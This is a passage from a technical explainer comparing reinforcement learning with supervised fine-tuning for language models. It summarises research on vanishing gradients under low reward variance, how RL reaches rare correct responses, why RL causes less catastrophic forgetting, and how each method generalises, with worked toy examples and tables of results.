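size of the gradient ≤ 6 L γ × SD^(2/3)

where L is the response length in tokens, γ measures how strongly the parameters can affect the logits, and SD is the standard deviation of the reward over the model's own responses. As SD approaches zero, so does the gradient, even if the average reward is poor.

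In the toy case, this happens because the expected push on a response's logit is its probability times its advantage. If SD is small, any response with a substantial probability must have a reward close to the average, so its advantage is small. A response with a very different reward must have a tiny probability, so the push is small in both cases. When whole responses are the options of one softmax, the sizes of all the pushes add up to at most SD.

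GRPO divides advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which only partly offsets this. *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) derives a bound for GRPO with right-or-wrong rewards that is still proportional to the standard deviation. *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) shows that when successes are rare, GRPO's expected update shrinks at least in proportion to the pass rate, since most groups contain no correct response and so have zero advantages. Adam doesn't solve the problem either, because it rescales the gradient of the whole batch, and prompts with varied rewards still dominate the update.

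Razin and colleagues also compared training times in a simplified linear model. The time RL needs grows at least as fast as 1/SD², while the time SFT needs grows no faster than the logarithm of 1/SD. The toy case behaves similarly. Suppose that only C earns a reward, and that RL takes exact average steps of size 1, with no sampling noise:

| C's starting probability | RL steps until C passes 0.5 | SFT steps until C passes 0.5 |
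|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | about 70 | 4 |
| 0.0001 | about 6,400 | 7 |

SFT can make almost any text likely in a few steps, good or bad, but someone has to supply the text. RL is slow to make rare responses more likely, which is an advantage when those responses exploit a flaw in the reward.

### The experiments, and a short phase of SFT

Razin and colleagues looked for vanishing gradients in GRUE, a benchmark of seven text-generation datasets, using the small models GPT-2 and T5-base. They estimated each prompt's reward SD from ten responses. Three datasets had many prompts with a low average reward and almost no variation in reward. For two of these, NarrativeQA and ToTTo, they measured the correlation between a prompt's initial reward SD and how much its reward changed in training. The correlations were 0.48 and 0.46 for RL with PPO, but 0.05 and 0.16 for SFT.

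Poor exploration could have produced the same pattern, so they also trained small classifiers, whose expected gradients they could calculate exactly. They first trained each classifier to spread its probability over several labels per example. For some examples, they then rewarded only a label outside that set. RL made very slow progress on those examples even with exact gradients, while SFT quickly reached the maximum reward.

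On the text datasets, a short phase of SFT before RL helped, but higher learning rates, higher temperatures and entropy bonuses didn't. On NarrativeQA, SFT with 1% of the labelled prompts and 40% of the usual steps let RL reach 96% of the reward it reached after a full SFT phase.

The models' initial mistakes may explain why so little SFT was enough. T5-base often continued the input text instead of answering the question, so nearly all its responses got the same low score. Training on demonstrations made proper answers common enough to sample, and these answers varied in score, so RL could reinforce the better ones. Every prompt in the dataset called for the same kind of answer, so a few examples could help with all of them.

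These early results come from small models, and the experiments did not use rewards learned from human feedback. Today's models usually follow instructions before RL begins, so the problem now arises mainly with hard tasks, where the model answers in the right form but is almost always wrong.

SFT can prepare a model for those too. In the experiments in *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025), accuracy levelled off during next-token training, then rose rapidly under GRPO while responses grew longer. The paper suggests that RL first makes the long, correct solutions in the SFT data more common, and goes beyond that data only later.

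### Rare proofs and rank bias

Even when a rare correct response appears in a batch, training may not make it more likely. He, Fried and Welleck (2025), in *Rewarding the Unlikely*, studied this in formal theorem proving, where a program called Lean checks every proof. They trained DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT with GRPO on about 9,600 theorems, with 32 attempts at each. For the first 800 theorems, they ranked the sampled proofs by their original probability and checked which correct ones had become more likely by the end of training. The correct proofs that were likeliest at the start had often become more likely, but the rarest almost never had, a pattern they call rank bias.

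He et al. suspect that the optimiser is the cause, because GRPO's objective gives the same credit for a 20% increase in a proof's probability whether the proof is rare or common. The toy case suggests a simpler explanation, since B pulls ahead of C even under exact gradient ascent. Real proofs share tokens and parameters, so both effects could contribute.

Their remedy, the unlikeliness reward, gives a correct response less credit if it ranks high in its group. The most probable response has rank 0, and a correct response earns

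1 − 0.25 × (G − rank) / G

while an incorrect one still earns 0. Take a group of four proofs in which only the third most probable is wrong. The correct ones earn 0.75, 0.81 and 0.94 instead of 1 each. After subtracting the group's average, their advantages are 0.125, 0.19 and 0.31, so the rarest proof gets 2.5 times as much credit as the likeliest, a distinction within a prompt that MaxRL doesn't make. Groups in which every proof is correct still contribute nothing, because the program skips them before it adjusts the rewards.

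Taking more gradient steps on each batch also helped. During the first step, likely proofs may pass PPO's clipping threshold and drop out of the update, which leaves later steps to act mostly on the rare ones. The table gives the number of training theorems proved at least once in 32 attempts:

| Method | Steps per batch | Theorems proved, out of 9,600 |
|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 7,707 |
| GRPO | 1 | 7,860 |
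| GRPO | 2 | 8,008 |
| GRPO | 3 | 8,006 |
| Unlikeliness reward | 1 | 8,023 |
| Unlikeliness reward | 2 | 8,065 |

Each theorem appeared only once, so these counts don't reflect practice on the same theorem. The last four runs also used a KL penalty five times as strong as the first GRPO run's. In a separate run, the stronger penalty alone stopped the decline in pass@k at large k, but the scores were barely better than the original model's. The unlikeliness reward slightly lowered pass@1. Each additional step per batch added about 70 seconds to a cycle that already took 190 seconds, and training became unstable at four steps per batch.

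### How training can reach an unseen response

The optimum of KL-penalised RL can give a high probability to a response that started with almost none. If C were the only correct response and started at 0.0001, the optimum with β = 0.1 would give it a probability of 0.69. The obstacle is sampling C during training. *SAGE* (Lee, Kang and Hwang, 2026) cites a theorem that any correct response with more than a negligible probability after KL-penalised RL already had more than a negligible probability before it. The theorem assumes that "negligible" means too rare to show up in the samples, so it doesn't limit the optimum itself.

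Training on other responses can raise the probability of C because the model uses the same parameters for all of them. Suppose a solution needs ten steps, and the model gets each one right with probability 0.2. The whole solution then has a probability of about 10⁻⁷, and the model needs nearly 7 million samples for an even chance of producing it. If practice on easier problems raises the probability of each step to 0.5, the solution becomes about 9,500 times as likely, even if it never appeared in a batch, and about 710 samples are enough.

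Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, tested this with puzzles from Manufactoria, a game about sorting robots, which they rewrote in a programming language they designed. In one family of puzzles, Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of the 100 test puzzles with 128 attempts at each, and ordinary GRPO made no progress. They then gave partial credit for each test case that a program passed. Progress stalled after about 100 steps, with fewer than 1 program in 10,000 fully correct, which at 768 samples per step is less than one success every 13 steps.

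Training then rewarded only complete solutions. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 more steps, then rose suddenly to nearly 100%. Practice on a related family of pattern-matching puzzles also worked in place of partial credit, but practice on an equally difficult family based on comparing numbers did not. On a harder family, even partial credit never led to a complete solution.

In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) could follow the intermediate stages directly. They trained a small model from scratch to rewrite strings of letters by fixed rules, one rule at a time. They then used RL to reward it for reducing a long string to a given letter within 256 tokens. On the harder problems, applying one rule at a time took too many tokens, so the model needed shortcuts that were absent from its training data. For example, if "ae"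 becomes "c" and "bc" becomes "a", then "bae" can become "a" in one step.

RL first made the model better at single rules. Combined rules started to become more common after about 5,000 iterations and outnumbered single rules by about iteration 12,500. The original model solved none of the problems at the two hardest levels in 1,024 attempts, while the trained model could solve such problems within 16 attempts. Shortcuts appeared only if the original training data had contained chains of reductions, and equally frequent isolated reductions weren't enough.

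Repeated SFT on the model's own successes improved the model faster than GRPO at first but levelled off earlier. SFT made invalid steps more likely when they appeared in successful attempts, while GRPO also made them less likely when they appeared in failures. The two updates match when averaged over many fresh samples, so the gap probably comes from using small batches.

Abdulsalam and colleagues repeated the test on Qwen3-4B with logic circuits. An initial SFT phase taught the model to simplify one gate at a time. At the four levels that needed shortcuts, it rarely succeeded in 1,024 attempts before RL. After RL, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of the 40 circuits at each level within 16 attempts. It also used a shortcut that the training problems had never required. In both tasks, the original model failed partly because of the token limit, and with a higher limit it might have solved some of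 the problems step by step.

### How many successes a run needs

Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, measured how much success a rare action needs before reinforcement learning makes it more common. They trained small models from scratch on text games in which a key usually opens a chest. In some games the key never works, and the player has to use another tool, such as a hammer. After two failures with the key, switching tools is more likely to work than trying the key again. They controlled how often the training games showed players switching at that point, and then applied GRPO.

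Most runs learned to switch for all nine types of obstacle or for none. Before RL, the team calculated the expected number of groups in a run with at least one attempt that switched and won. Runs had a 10% chance of learning to switch when this number was about 10, a 50% chance when it was about 35, and a 90% chance when it was about 80. A second such attempt in the same group added little to the chance. When the researchers divided 102,400 attempts into groups of 4 or 16, 9 of 10 runs learned to switch, compared with 1 of 10 for groups of 256.

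When the training games showed the model switching to the alternative tool in at most 1 of 232 such decisions, all 90 runs failed, and RL reduced the remaining probability of switching by a quarter to a half. But at the 1-in-232 level, 15 of 20 runs succeeded with four or eight times as much training. In one run, the model never tried the alternative tool on one type of obstacle during RL, yet its probability of switching there rose by 93 percentage points because it had learned the general habit from the other obstacles.

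The figure of 35 is specific to these games and this training setup. The largest model had 85 million parameters, and the team hasn't yet tested the count on a large pretrained model.

### Long runs on ordinary problems

Released models show much less of this. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compared 20 open RL-trained models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, with the reasoning models they started from. Yang looked for problems that the RL model could solve but the starting model had answered wrongly in all eight attempts, none of which ran out of tokens. After Yang subtracted the reverse cases, these problems added at most 2.1 percentage points to pass@1 on any of four sets of physics and mathematics problems.

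Yang also examined 144 physics problems that only the RL model had seemed to solve, and confirmed this for just five. For most of the others, the starting model also found the answer when given more attempts. Similarly, *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) found that a short RL run corrected the model's answers to 29 GSM8K problems, and that the starting model could solve all 29 when given 64 samples each.

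Longer training did not reliably help. Across the 16 models with a known number of training steps, the correlation between steps and new problems solved was only 0.13. Very long runs may still help, since ProRL v2, trained for 3,000 steps, produced two of the five confirmed physics solutions. Yang's method may miss some new abilities because it excludes problems on which the starting model ran out of tokens.

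Yang trained an 8-billion-parameter model for up to 60 updates and found that its success rate on a problem rose only after it had sampled a correct answer to that problem. Repeated training on 60 hard problems raised the success rate on them from 0.10 to 0.28, but didn't improve performance on 293 other hard problems.

In the puzzle, rewriting and chest experiments, many training problems depended on the same missing skill, so a success on one helped with the rest. Sun and colleagues argue that a large mixed dataset gives a model too little practice on any one kind of hard problem for this to happen. That would explain why extra steps on ordinary mathematics data add so little, but nobody has tested it by training one copy of a model on a set of hard problems alone and another copy on a large mixture that includes them.

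## Why does reinforcement learning disturb other abilities less?

A model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so training it on chemistry questions can change how it writes code. When training badly damages an older ability, researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Three teams reported at about the same time that RL causes much less of it than SFT. They disagreed about the cause, and a fourth team has since argued that much of the difference comes from the choice of learning rate.

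### Equal gains, unequal losses

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on three tasks: solving mathematics problems, answering chemistry questions and choosing the right calls to software tools. They also trained OpenVLA, a robot-control model with 7 billion parameters, to pick up a can in a simulator. The RL runs used rewards of 0 and 1 and no KL penalty. To measure forgetting, they tested the language models on six unrelated benchmarks covering common sense, factual knowledge, instruction following and programming. They tested OpenVLA on opening and closing drawers.

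A method might forget less only because it learned less, so the comparison has to hold performance on the new task equal. The team trained dozens of models with each method, varying the learning rate and other settings, and plotted the best old-task score that each method achieved at each level of new-task performance. As new-task scores rose, old-task scores barely changed with RL but fell with SFT. The drop was steepest in mathematics, where even a small gain on the new task came with a sharp loss on the old ones. In chemistry and tool use, SFT models kept some of their old abilities at moderate new-task accuracy but lost them quickly as they approached their best new-task results. Larger models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, started with higher old-task scores but showed the same trade-off when trained with SFT on chemistry.

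The demonstrations came from other models. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the mathematics solutions, GPT-4o wrote the chemistry answers, and RT-1, an older robot model, supplied the robot's movements. The two methods therefore differed in the source of their responses as well as in their loss.

### Distance from the original model

To find out what determines forgetting, Shenfeld and colleagues ran a much smaller experiment. A network gets an image of a handwritten digit and must output any digit of the same parity, so 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 are all correct for a picture of a 4. They first trained the network on this task together with recognising items of clothing, then trained it further on the digits alone and measured how much worse it became at recognising clothing. RL rewarded any digit of the right parity, while SFT used arbitrary labels, for example 0 for every even digit and 1 for every odd one.

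About 500 runs per method fell close to a single curve when the team plotted forgetting against KL(π₀ ‖ π), where π₀ is the original model and π the trained one. They measured this divergence only on the new task. A quadratic curve fitted the results with an R² of 0.96, which means that it accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting. A second arbitrary set of SFT labels gave a different trade-off between learning and forgetting but the same curve. Other measures predicted forgetting less well:

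| Measure of change | R² |
|---|---|
| KL(π₀ ‖ π) | 0.96 |
| KL(π ‖ π₀) | 0.93 |
| Total variation between the two distributions | 0.80 |
| Change in the weights (three measures) | 0.34 to 0.58 |
| Change in internal activations (two measures) | 0.52 to 0.55 |

In the language models, the same kind of curve fit the data with an R² of 0.71. If the relationship holds generally, a developer can estimate the damage to old abilities during training without testing each one.

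The toy case shows why RL tends to stay closer. Ten SFT steps on C take the pass rate to 0.954. RL can reach the same pass rate with a much smaller change, because it mostly moves probability from A to B, which was already fairly likely:

| Model with a pass rate of 0.954 | A (wrong) | B (correct) | C (correct) | KL(π₀ ‖ π) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on C | 0.046 | 0.044 | 0.910 | 2.41 |
| RL | 0.046 | 0.949 | 0.005 | 1.57 |
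| Closest possible | 0.046 | 0.922 | 0.032 | 1.56 |

The closest possible model keeps B and C in their original ratio of 29 to 1. RL produces a slightly different model because the ratio of B to C increases during training.

This suggests that SFT on well-chosen responses should cause even less forgetting than RL, and in the digit experiment it did. Shenfeld and colleagues calculated the fully correct distribution nearest to the original network and used labels drawn from it for SFT. This gave the best trade-off of any method they tried. In another control, SFT on the outputs of an RL-trained model matched RL's trade-off. Both results suggest that the responses a model learns matter more than whether it learns them through SFT or RL.

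Shenfeld and colleagues also examined a claim that RL causes less forgetting because it changes only a small fraction of the parameters. They traced this sparsity to rounding. The usual 16-bit number format is too imprecise to record very small updates, which makes many parameters appear unchanged. With 32-bit numbers, the models performed equally well and the sparsity disappeared.

### Fresh samples or penalties?

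RL differs from SFT on demonstrations in two ways that could keep the model close to its starting point. It trains on the model's own responses, and it usually penalises the bad ones. Shenfeld and colleagues separated these on the chemistry task by comparing four methods:

| | No penalties | Penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own current responses | REINFORCE with rewards of 0 and 1 | GRPO |
| Responses from other models | SFT | SimPO |

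SimPO, a method related to DPO, trained the model on pairs of correct and incorrect responses. REINFORCE caused about as little forgetting as GRPO, while SimPO caused about as much as SFT. REINFORCE and GRPO, which used the model's own responses, also reached the same accuracy as the other two methods with a much smaller KL divergence. Penalizing incorrect responses therefore doesn't seem to explain the difference in forgetting. But this was one task with one small model, and SimPO differs from GRPO in its loss as well as in the source of its responses.

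The paper also offers a proof for rewards of 0 and 1. If a model repeatedly samples responses, discards the wrong ones and fits the rest, it converges to the policy with the smallest KL(π ‖ π₀) among the fully correct policies it can represent. The proof assumes a nearly exact fit in each round and an idealised family of policies. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks don't generally form such a family.

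Ordinary policy-gradient steps are much smaller than that. In the toy case, exact steps eventually move nearly all the probability to B, which gives a KL(π ‖ π₀) of 1.24. The minimum is 1.20, and putting everything on C gives 4.61. So the theorem's conclusion isn't exact for small steps, but it is nearly right here. The theorem also uses KL(π ‖ π₀), while the best predictor of forgetting was KL(π₀ ‖ π), although both rank the toy models the same way.

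### Refreshing the data

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion about on-policy data with larger models. They trained Llama and Qwen models on instruction following, general knowledge (the MMLU benchmark) and Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For SFT, they used only correct responses generated by Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. After training a model on one task, they tested it on the other two, on the MATH benchmark and on two sets of safety tests. The table gives the gain on the new task, then the average loss on the rest, in percentage points. A negative loss is a small improvement.

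| Model and new task | SFT | REINFORCE | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, instructions | 25.2 / 27.8 | 17.8 / 7.7 | 18.4 / 3.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU | 11.1 / 38.5 | 8.6 / −0.1 | 14.6 / −0.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Countdown | 25.5 / 36.4 | 7.5 / −0.8 | 60.4 / −0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, instructions | 24.2 / 5.6 | 5.7 / 2.9 | 17.0 / 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU | 9.4 / 14.6 | 6.4 / −0.6 | 8.4 / 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Countdown | 10.4 / 29.2 | 11.9 / −0.1 | 29.2 / −0.3 |

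Some of these losses may reflect the form of the answers more than missing knowledge. On AlpacaEval, which compares a model's conversational replies with GPT-4's, the Llama model won 41.6% of the time before training. After training on Countdown, it won 0.0% of the time with SFT and 42.0% with RL. A model that had learned to treat every message as a number puzzle would score zero even if it had lost no knowledge.

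Removing GRPO's KL penalty made little difference, except for the Llama models on instruction following. The penalty therefore isn't the main reason GRPO disturbs other abilities less. Shenfeld and colleagues' results, obtained without a KL penalty, are consistent with this.

Fine-tuning a model on a single batch of its own responses caused much more forgetting than RL for a similar gain. In this variant, called Self-SFT, the original model wrote five responses per prompt, and the team fine-tuned it on the correct ones. Keeping only the original model's correct responses gives the fully correct distribution closest to that model, but five samples per prompt represent this distribution poorly. Long responses are almost never identical, so each exact text starts with a probability near zero, and SFT raises that probability again on every pass. RL uses each sample only briefly before drawing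 new ones.

Chen and colleagues then had the model write new responses at the start of each epoch. This version, Iterative-SFT, matched or beat the accuracy of SFT on the larger model's responses, with little or no forgetting. It is also practical, because generating responses once per epoch takes much less compute than sampling at every step. SFT on responses saved from a GRPO run also forgot only slightly more than GRPO. It remains unclear why training on saved responses from an RL run causes so much less forgetting than training on saved responses from the original model.

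### A simulation with two peaks

Chen and colleagues used a simulation to explain why RL disturbs old abilities less than SFT does, although the standard account of KL divergence might suggest the opposite. In that account, SFT covers its whole target, while RL can settle on part of it. The simulation's target was a curve with two peaks, a large one for old knowledge and a small one for the new task.

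When the trained model could have only one peak, RL lost more of the old knowledge than SFT, as usually expected. By the time each method overlapped 90% with the new peak, SFT had lost 0.64 of its overlap with the old one and RL had lost 0.70. The result reversed when the model started with two peaks, one near the old knowledge and one some distance from the new task. SFT stretched the second peak and took probability from the first, losing 0.12 of the old overlap. RL moved the second peak to the new task and left the first nearly intact. Chen and colleagues think a language model, which already produces many kinds of text, is more like the model with two peaks.

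The simulation is not conclusive. SFT used a learning rate 15 times as high as RL's. At RL's rate, SFT didn't reach the new peak in the time allowed, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the divergence from that of the learning rate. RL also began to cause forgetting as the new task moved further from the model's second peak. And the simulation puts old and new knowledge in one distribution, whereas in a language model they usually belong to different prompts and interfere through shared parameters.

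### How well the KL law holds

Chen and colleagues also tested the relationship between KL divergence and forgetting in their own runs. GRPO had both the smallest divergences and the least forgetting, as Shenfeld and colleagues would predict, but the correlation across all models, methods and tasks was only 0.52. For Llama-3.2-1B trained on MMLU, Self-SFT produced a smaller KL divergence than ordinary SFT (39.3 compared with 48.4) but a larger drop on the other tasks (34.6 points compared with 28.9).

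Comparisons between tasks fit even less well. GRPO on Countdown moved the same small model by a KL divergence of 70.6 with no loss in its other abilities, while SFT on instruction following moved it by 61.1 with a loss of 26.2 points. Response length may partly explain this, because the KL divergence of a sequence adds up over its tokens. Even so, a developer couldn't infer the loss directly from the size of the divergence.

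*Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) also finds that the divergence between outputs doesn't fully predict forgetting. It examined circuits, the groups of components that carry out a particular computation, in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct while the model learned to answer science questions. The model learned the new task faster with SFT than with RL, but SFT disrupted more of the original circuits. Shenfeld and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared how models represented random Wikipedia paragraphs. At similar accuracy on the new task, the RL model's similarity to the original was 0.94 and the SFT model's was 0.56. These measurements describe the damage in more detail but don't establish its cause, and Shenfeld and colleagues say they have no mechanism to explain why a large shift on one task should harm others.

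### A rival explanation

In *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*, Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2025) studied a harder case, in which a model learns several tasks in a row. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, which handles images as well as text, on seven sets of questions about pictures and diagrams. After the last task, scores were an average of 10.4 points below each task's best with SFT and 2.3 points below with GRPO. Accuracy on ScienceQA, the first task, fell from 95.2% to 76.1% with SFT and from 95.6% to 93.0% with GRPO.

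SFT also lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU that tests general abilities, from 47.5% to 30.6%, while GRPO left it about the same, at 48.3%. SFT on all seven tasks at once still lowered the score to 33.2%, so training on them one after another wasn't the only cause.

Lai and colleagues attribute RL's advantage to selective updates. Under GRPO, the model learns nothing from a group of responses that all earn the same reward. SFT pushes the model towards the demonstration even when it has already mastered the question or has no chance of answering it. On this view, RL avoids many large changes that would teach the model little and might damage its other abilities. They describe this explanation as empirically motivated but not formally proven.

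Other results suggest that selective updates aren't the main reason. REINFORCE with rewards of 0 and 1 and no baseline still updates on prompts that the model always gets right, yet in Chen and colleagues' experiments it caused nearly as little forgetting as GRPO. Self-SFT makes no update on prompts where every sample was wrong, because it has no correct response to learn from, but it caused a lot of forgetting. In one of their own experiments, Lai and colleagues removed the prompts that the model had failed in every trial before RL began. Forgetting rose from 2.3 points to 4.5, but it should have stayed about the same if those prompts had little effect.

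In other experiments, GRPO resisted forgetting without written reasoning and without a KL penalty, which agrees with the rest of the evidence. The penalty still helped somewhat. Without it, training became unstable on the last three tasks, and the team had to restart it several times. On a test of whether the model describes objects that aren't in the picture, the model trained without the penalty scored 74.2% when it reasoned first, compared with 86.6% before training.

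The comparison with SFT isn't quite equal, however. SFT used a learning rate ten times as high as RL's. The model also learned more from SFT on one task, questions about medical images, where it scored 62.2% after SFT and 41.3% after GRPO. GRPO may have preserved other abilities better partly because it changed the model less overall.

*Simple Recipe Works* (2026) also found little forgetting when it trained robot-control models with RL on one task after another. Replacing RL with SFT caused catastrophic forgetting, but so did removing any other main component of the method. On-policy training was therefore necessary to prevent catastrophic forgetting in that setting, but not enough on its own.

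### The learning rate

Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, challenge the on-policy explanation most directly. They argue that researchers usually choose SFT's settings to maximise the score on the new task, and that gaining the last point or two can severely damage the model's other abilities. When they trained Qwen2.5-7B to use software tools, a lower learning rate and smaller batches reduced its score on the new task by 1.03 points but kept its score on the old ones 9.27 points higher.

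They also retested Chen and colleagues' worst case for SFT, Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU. With settings close to the original, they saw the same severe forgetting. With a lower learning rate and smaller batches, SFT gained more on MMLU than before, matched GRPO's gain and lost essentially nothing elsewhere. The demonstrations still came from another model, so retention didn't require on-policy data, at least in this case.

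Chen and colleagues had also tried a lower learning rate in Self-SFT runs. It reduced forgetting, but the model didn't reach the same accuracy on the new task, even after more epochs. Joshi and colleagues changed the batch size as well as the learning rate. For a fixed number of epochs, smaller batches give the model more steps, so it can still learn the task with small steps.

Joshi and colleagues mainly compare SFT with self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), a 2026 method that uses the same demonstrations on-policy. In SDFT, the model writes its own response, and the teacher is a slowly updated copy of the model that can also see the demonstration. The model learns to match the teacher's token probabilities along that response. They trained models on chemistry, tool use and questions from the American bar exam, and measured retention in nine areas, from programming to refusing harmful requests.

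With settings chosen by the sum of the new-task gain and the change in old abilities, SFT was highly competitive with SDFT. With settings chosen by new-task gain alone, both methods could cause a great deal of forgetting. SDFT worked well across a wider range of settings. When a model was trained on chemistry and then on tool use, SFT with the original settings reached 64% on tool use, but the model lost most of its new chemistry skill. With gentler settings in the second stage, SFT preserved both skills about as well as SDFT.

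These findings are consistent with the KL law, since smaller updates normally leave a model closer to where it started, but they weaken the claim that off-policy data makes forgetting unavoidable. Shenfeld and colleagues still found a clear gap after varying the learning rate for both methods and the batch size for SFT, so tuning may not remove the gap in every setting. On present evidence, on-policy training makes it easier to retain other abilities, but careful SFT can often retain them too.

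*Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) finds that low learning rates reduce forgetting during SFT but require many more steps. Mixing in some of the original pretraining data, known as replay, allowed a high learning rate without significant forgetting. *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) replays the model's own responses instead. The latest version of the model answers a small number of old prompts, and the answers that pass a reward filter are added to the new demonstrations as ordinary SFT examples. The paper attributes the benefit to the answers being on-policy, not to their quality alone. But replaying low-scoring responses did worse than replaying the original data, so quality evidently matters too.

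### Does RL also transfer better?

Keeping old abilities is different from applying a new one in unfamiliar conditions. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025), the best-known study of the second, Chu, Zhai and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B on two tasks and then tested it under changed rules. In a card game, the model had to combine four cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a street-navigation task, the model gave compass directions in training and had to say "left" or "right" in the test. The prompt always stated the current rule.

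Both methods started from the same model, which had already had some SFT, and received equal amounts of computation. The table gives accuracy under the changed rules, per game for the cards and per step for navigation:

| Task | Starting model | More SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards described in text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Cards shown as images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation from text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
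| Navigation from images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

The fall from 80.8% to 1.3% reflects forgetting as much as a failure to generalise. The starting model could already follow the changed instruction, and SFT on compass directions almost eliminated that ability. Changes in appearance gave a similar result. RL on black cards raised accuracy on red cards from 23.6% to 41.2%, while further SFT instead of RL lowered it to 13.7%.

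The methods differed in more than their loss. In SFT, the model learned to copy a single ideal answer from an expert solver, while in RL it trained on its own attempts, with feedback from a checker and a chance to revise. RL raised accuracy in the card game under the changed rule by 5.99 points when the model had ten attempts, but by only 0.48 points when it had one. Chu and colleagues also tried SFT on records that included mistakes and the checker's messages. Accuracy under the changed rule still fell, and they concluded that memorisation was due to "the fundamental nature of SFT training rather than the SFT data".

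Later work suggests that conclusion is too strong. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) attributes much of the memorisation to training prompts that never vary. If every prompt gives the same rule, a model can reach a low loss during SFT without using the rule. When the paper varied the instructions and added worked reasoning to the demonstrations, SFT matched or beat RL on the paper's decision-making tasks, including tests with changed instructions.

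*Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) gives a theoretical version of this point. In its simplified model, each step of a problem has K possible methods, and the test problems may need a different mix of methods from the training problems. RL does well on every mix. SFT does well if each method the test needs made up at least 1/log K of the training data (about 14% for K = 1,000). It gets at most half the answers right if each made up no more than 1/K (0.1%). The theorem doesn't cover the range between these thresholds. It is consistent with the toy case, where SFT on C alone teaches the model nothing about B.

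### RL as a repair

Jin, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage*, measured accuracy on the card game during SFT and then RL. During SFT, accuracy under the training rule kept rising, but accuracy under the changed rule peaked early and then declined.

| Model | Early SFT peak | End of SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-11B | 17.5% | 9.0% | 15.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 19.7% | 17.1% | 19.7% |

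RL recovered about three quarters of the accuracy Llama had lost and nearly all of what Qwen had lost, but it somewhat reduced accuracy under the training rule. It didn't raise either model above its early peak, so Jin and colleagues see RL here as restoring an ability that SFT had damaged rather than creating a new one. Stopping SFT at the peak would have left little to repair. After very long SFT, RL could no longer recover the lost accuracy, and Chu and colleagues reported the same failure in navigation.

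Jin and colleagues looked for the cause in the weight matrices, splitting each matrix into directions and their strengths. Both SFT and RL hardly changed the strengths but rotated the directions. Resetting the directions in the first quarter of the layers recovered 70 to 80% of the accuracy under changed rules. However, the two stages rotated the directions by almost the same angles, so the amount of rotation can't explain why SFT did damage and RL repaired it.

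### From mathematics to everything else

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, asked whether training on mathematics helps or harms other subjects. They tested more than 20 public reasoning models and found that the RL-trained ones consistently transferred better, whatever their size or family. Those models had different training data, so the team also ran its own comparison. Starting from Qwen3-14B-Base, they trained one model with GRPO and two with SFT on the same mathematics questions. Qwen3-32B wrote the SFT solutions, with its long "thinking" mode on for one set and off for the other. The table gives averages over four benchmarks in each group:

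| Model | Mathematics | Other reasoning | Other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 27.7% | 30.2% | 45.7% |
| SFT, thinking on | 49.8% | 45.3% | 21.1% |
| SFT, thinking off | 32.3% | 45.2% | 29.0% |
| RL | 53.8% | 51.0% | 53.2% |

SFT transferred well to other reasoning tasks, such as science questions and planning, but it harmed performance on tasks that need little reasoning, such as following instructions and answering questions in conversation. The form of the answers may contribute here too. When Huan and colleagues asked for a resignation email, the ranking of likely tokens had changed at 158 positions in the SFT model, many of them holding words like "Wait" and "Alternatively", and at 14 positions in the RL model. On instruction-following prompts, the KL divergence from the original model was 0.283 for the SFT model with thinking off and 0.019 for the RL model, which fits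 the account in *RL's Razor*.

Only the questions and final answers were the same in this comparison, although Huan and colleagues describe the data as identical. The SFT models learned from another model's solutions, including their style, while the RL model learned from its own. The gap could therefore come from the source of the text, the loss, or the learning rate. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) also attributes the gap partly to the data, and reports that filtering the SFT examples narrows it in models that handle images.

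Training a model with SFT on correct solutions from Huan and colleagues' RL model would separate these causes better. If that model transferred as well as the RL model, the source of the solutions would explain most of the gap. Tests of this kind by Shenfeld and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues measured forgetting, and in both cases SFT kept most of RL's advantage.

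## When should a developer use demonstrations, rewards or both?

Demonstrations and rewards both carry information about what makes a response good. Sometimes a developer derives both from the same data, and then it isn't obvious why RL should help.

### The puzzle of the learned reward

Suppose a developer has thousands of human judgements, each recording which of two responses a person preferred. The developer can train the language model on these judgements directly, as DPO does, or fit a reward model to them and then use RL. Researchers call the direct method offline and the RL method online, because only RL samples new responses during training. The online method usually gives better results. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) point out in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that this is surprising, because a reward model can't hold more information about people's preferences than the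 judgements it learned from, and sampling from the language model produces no new judgements.

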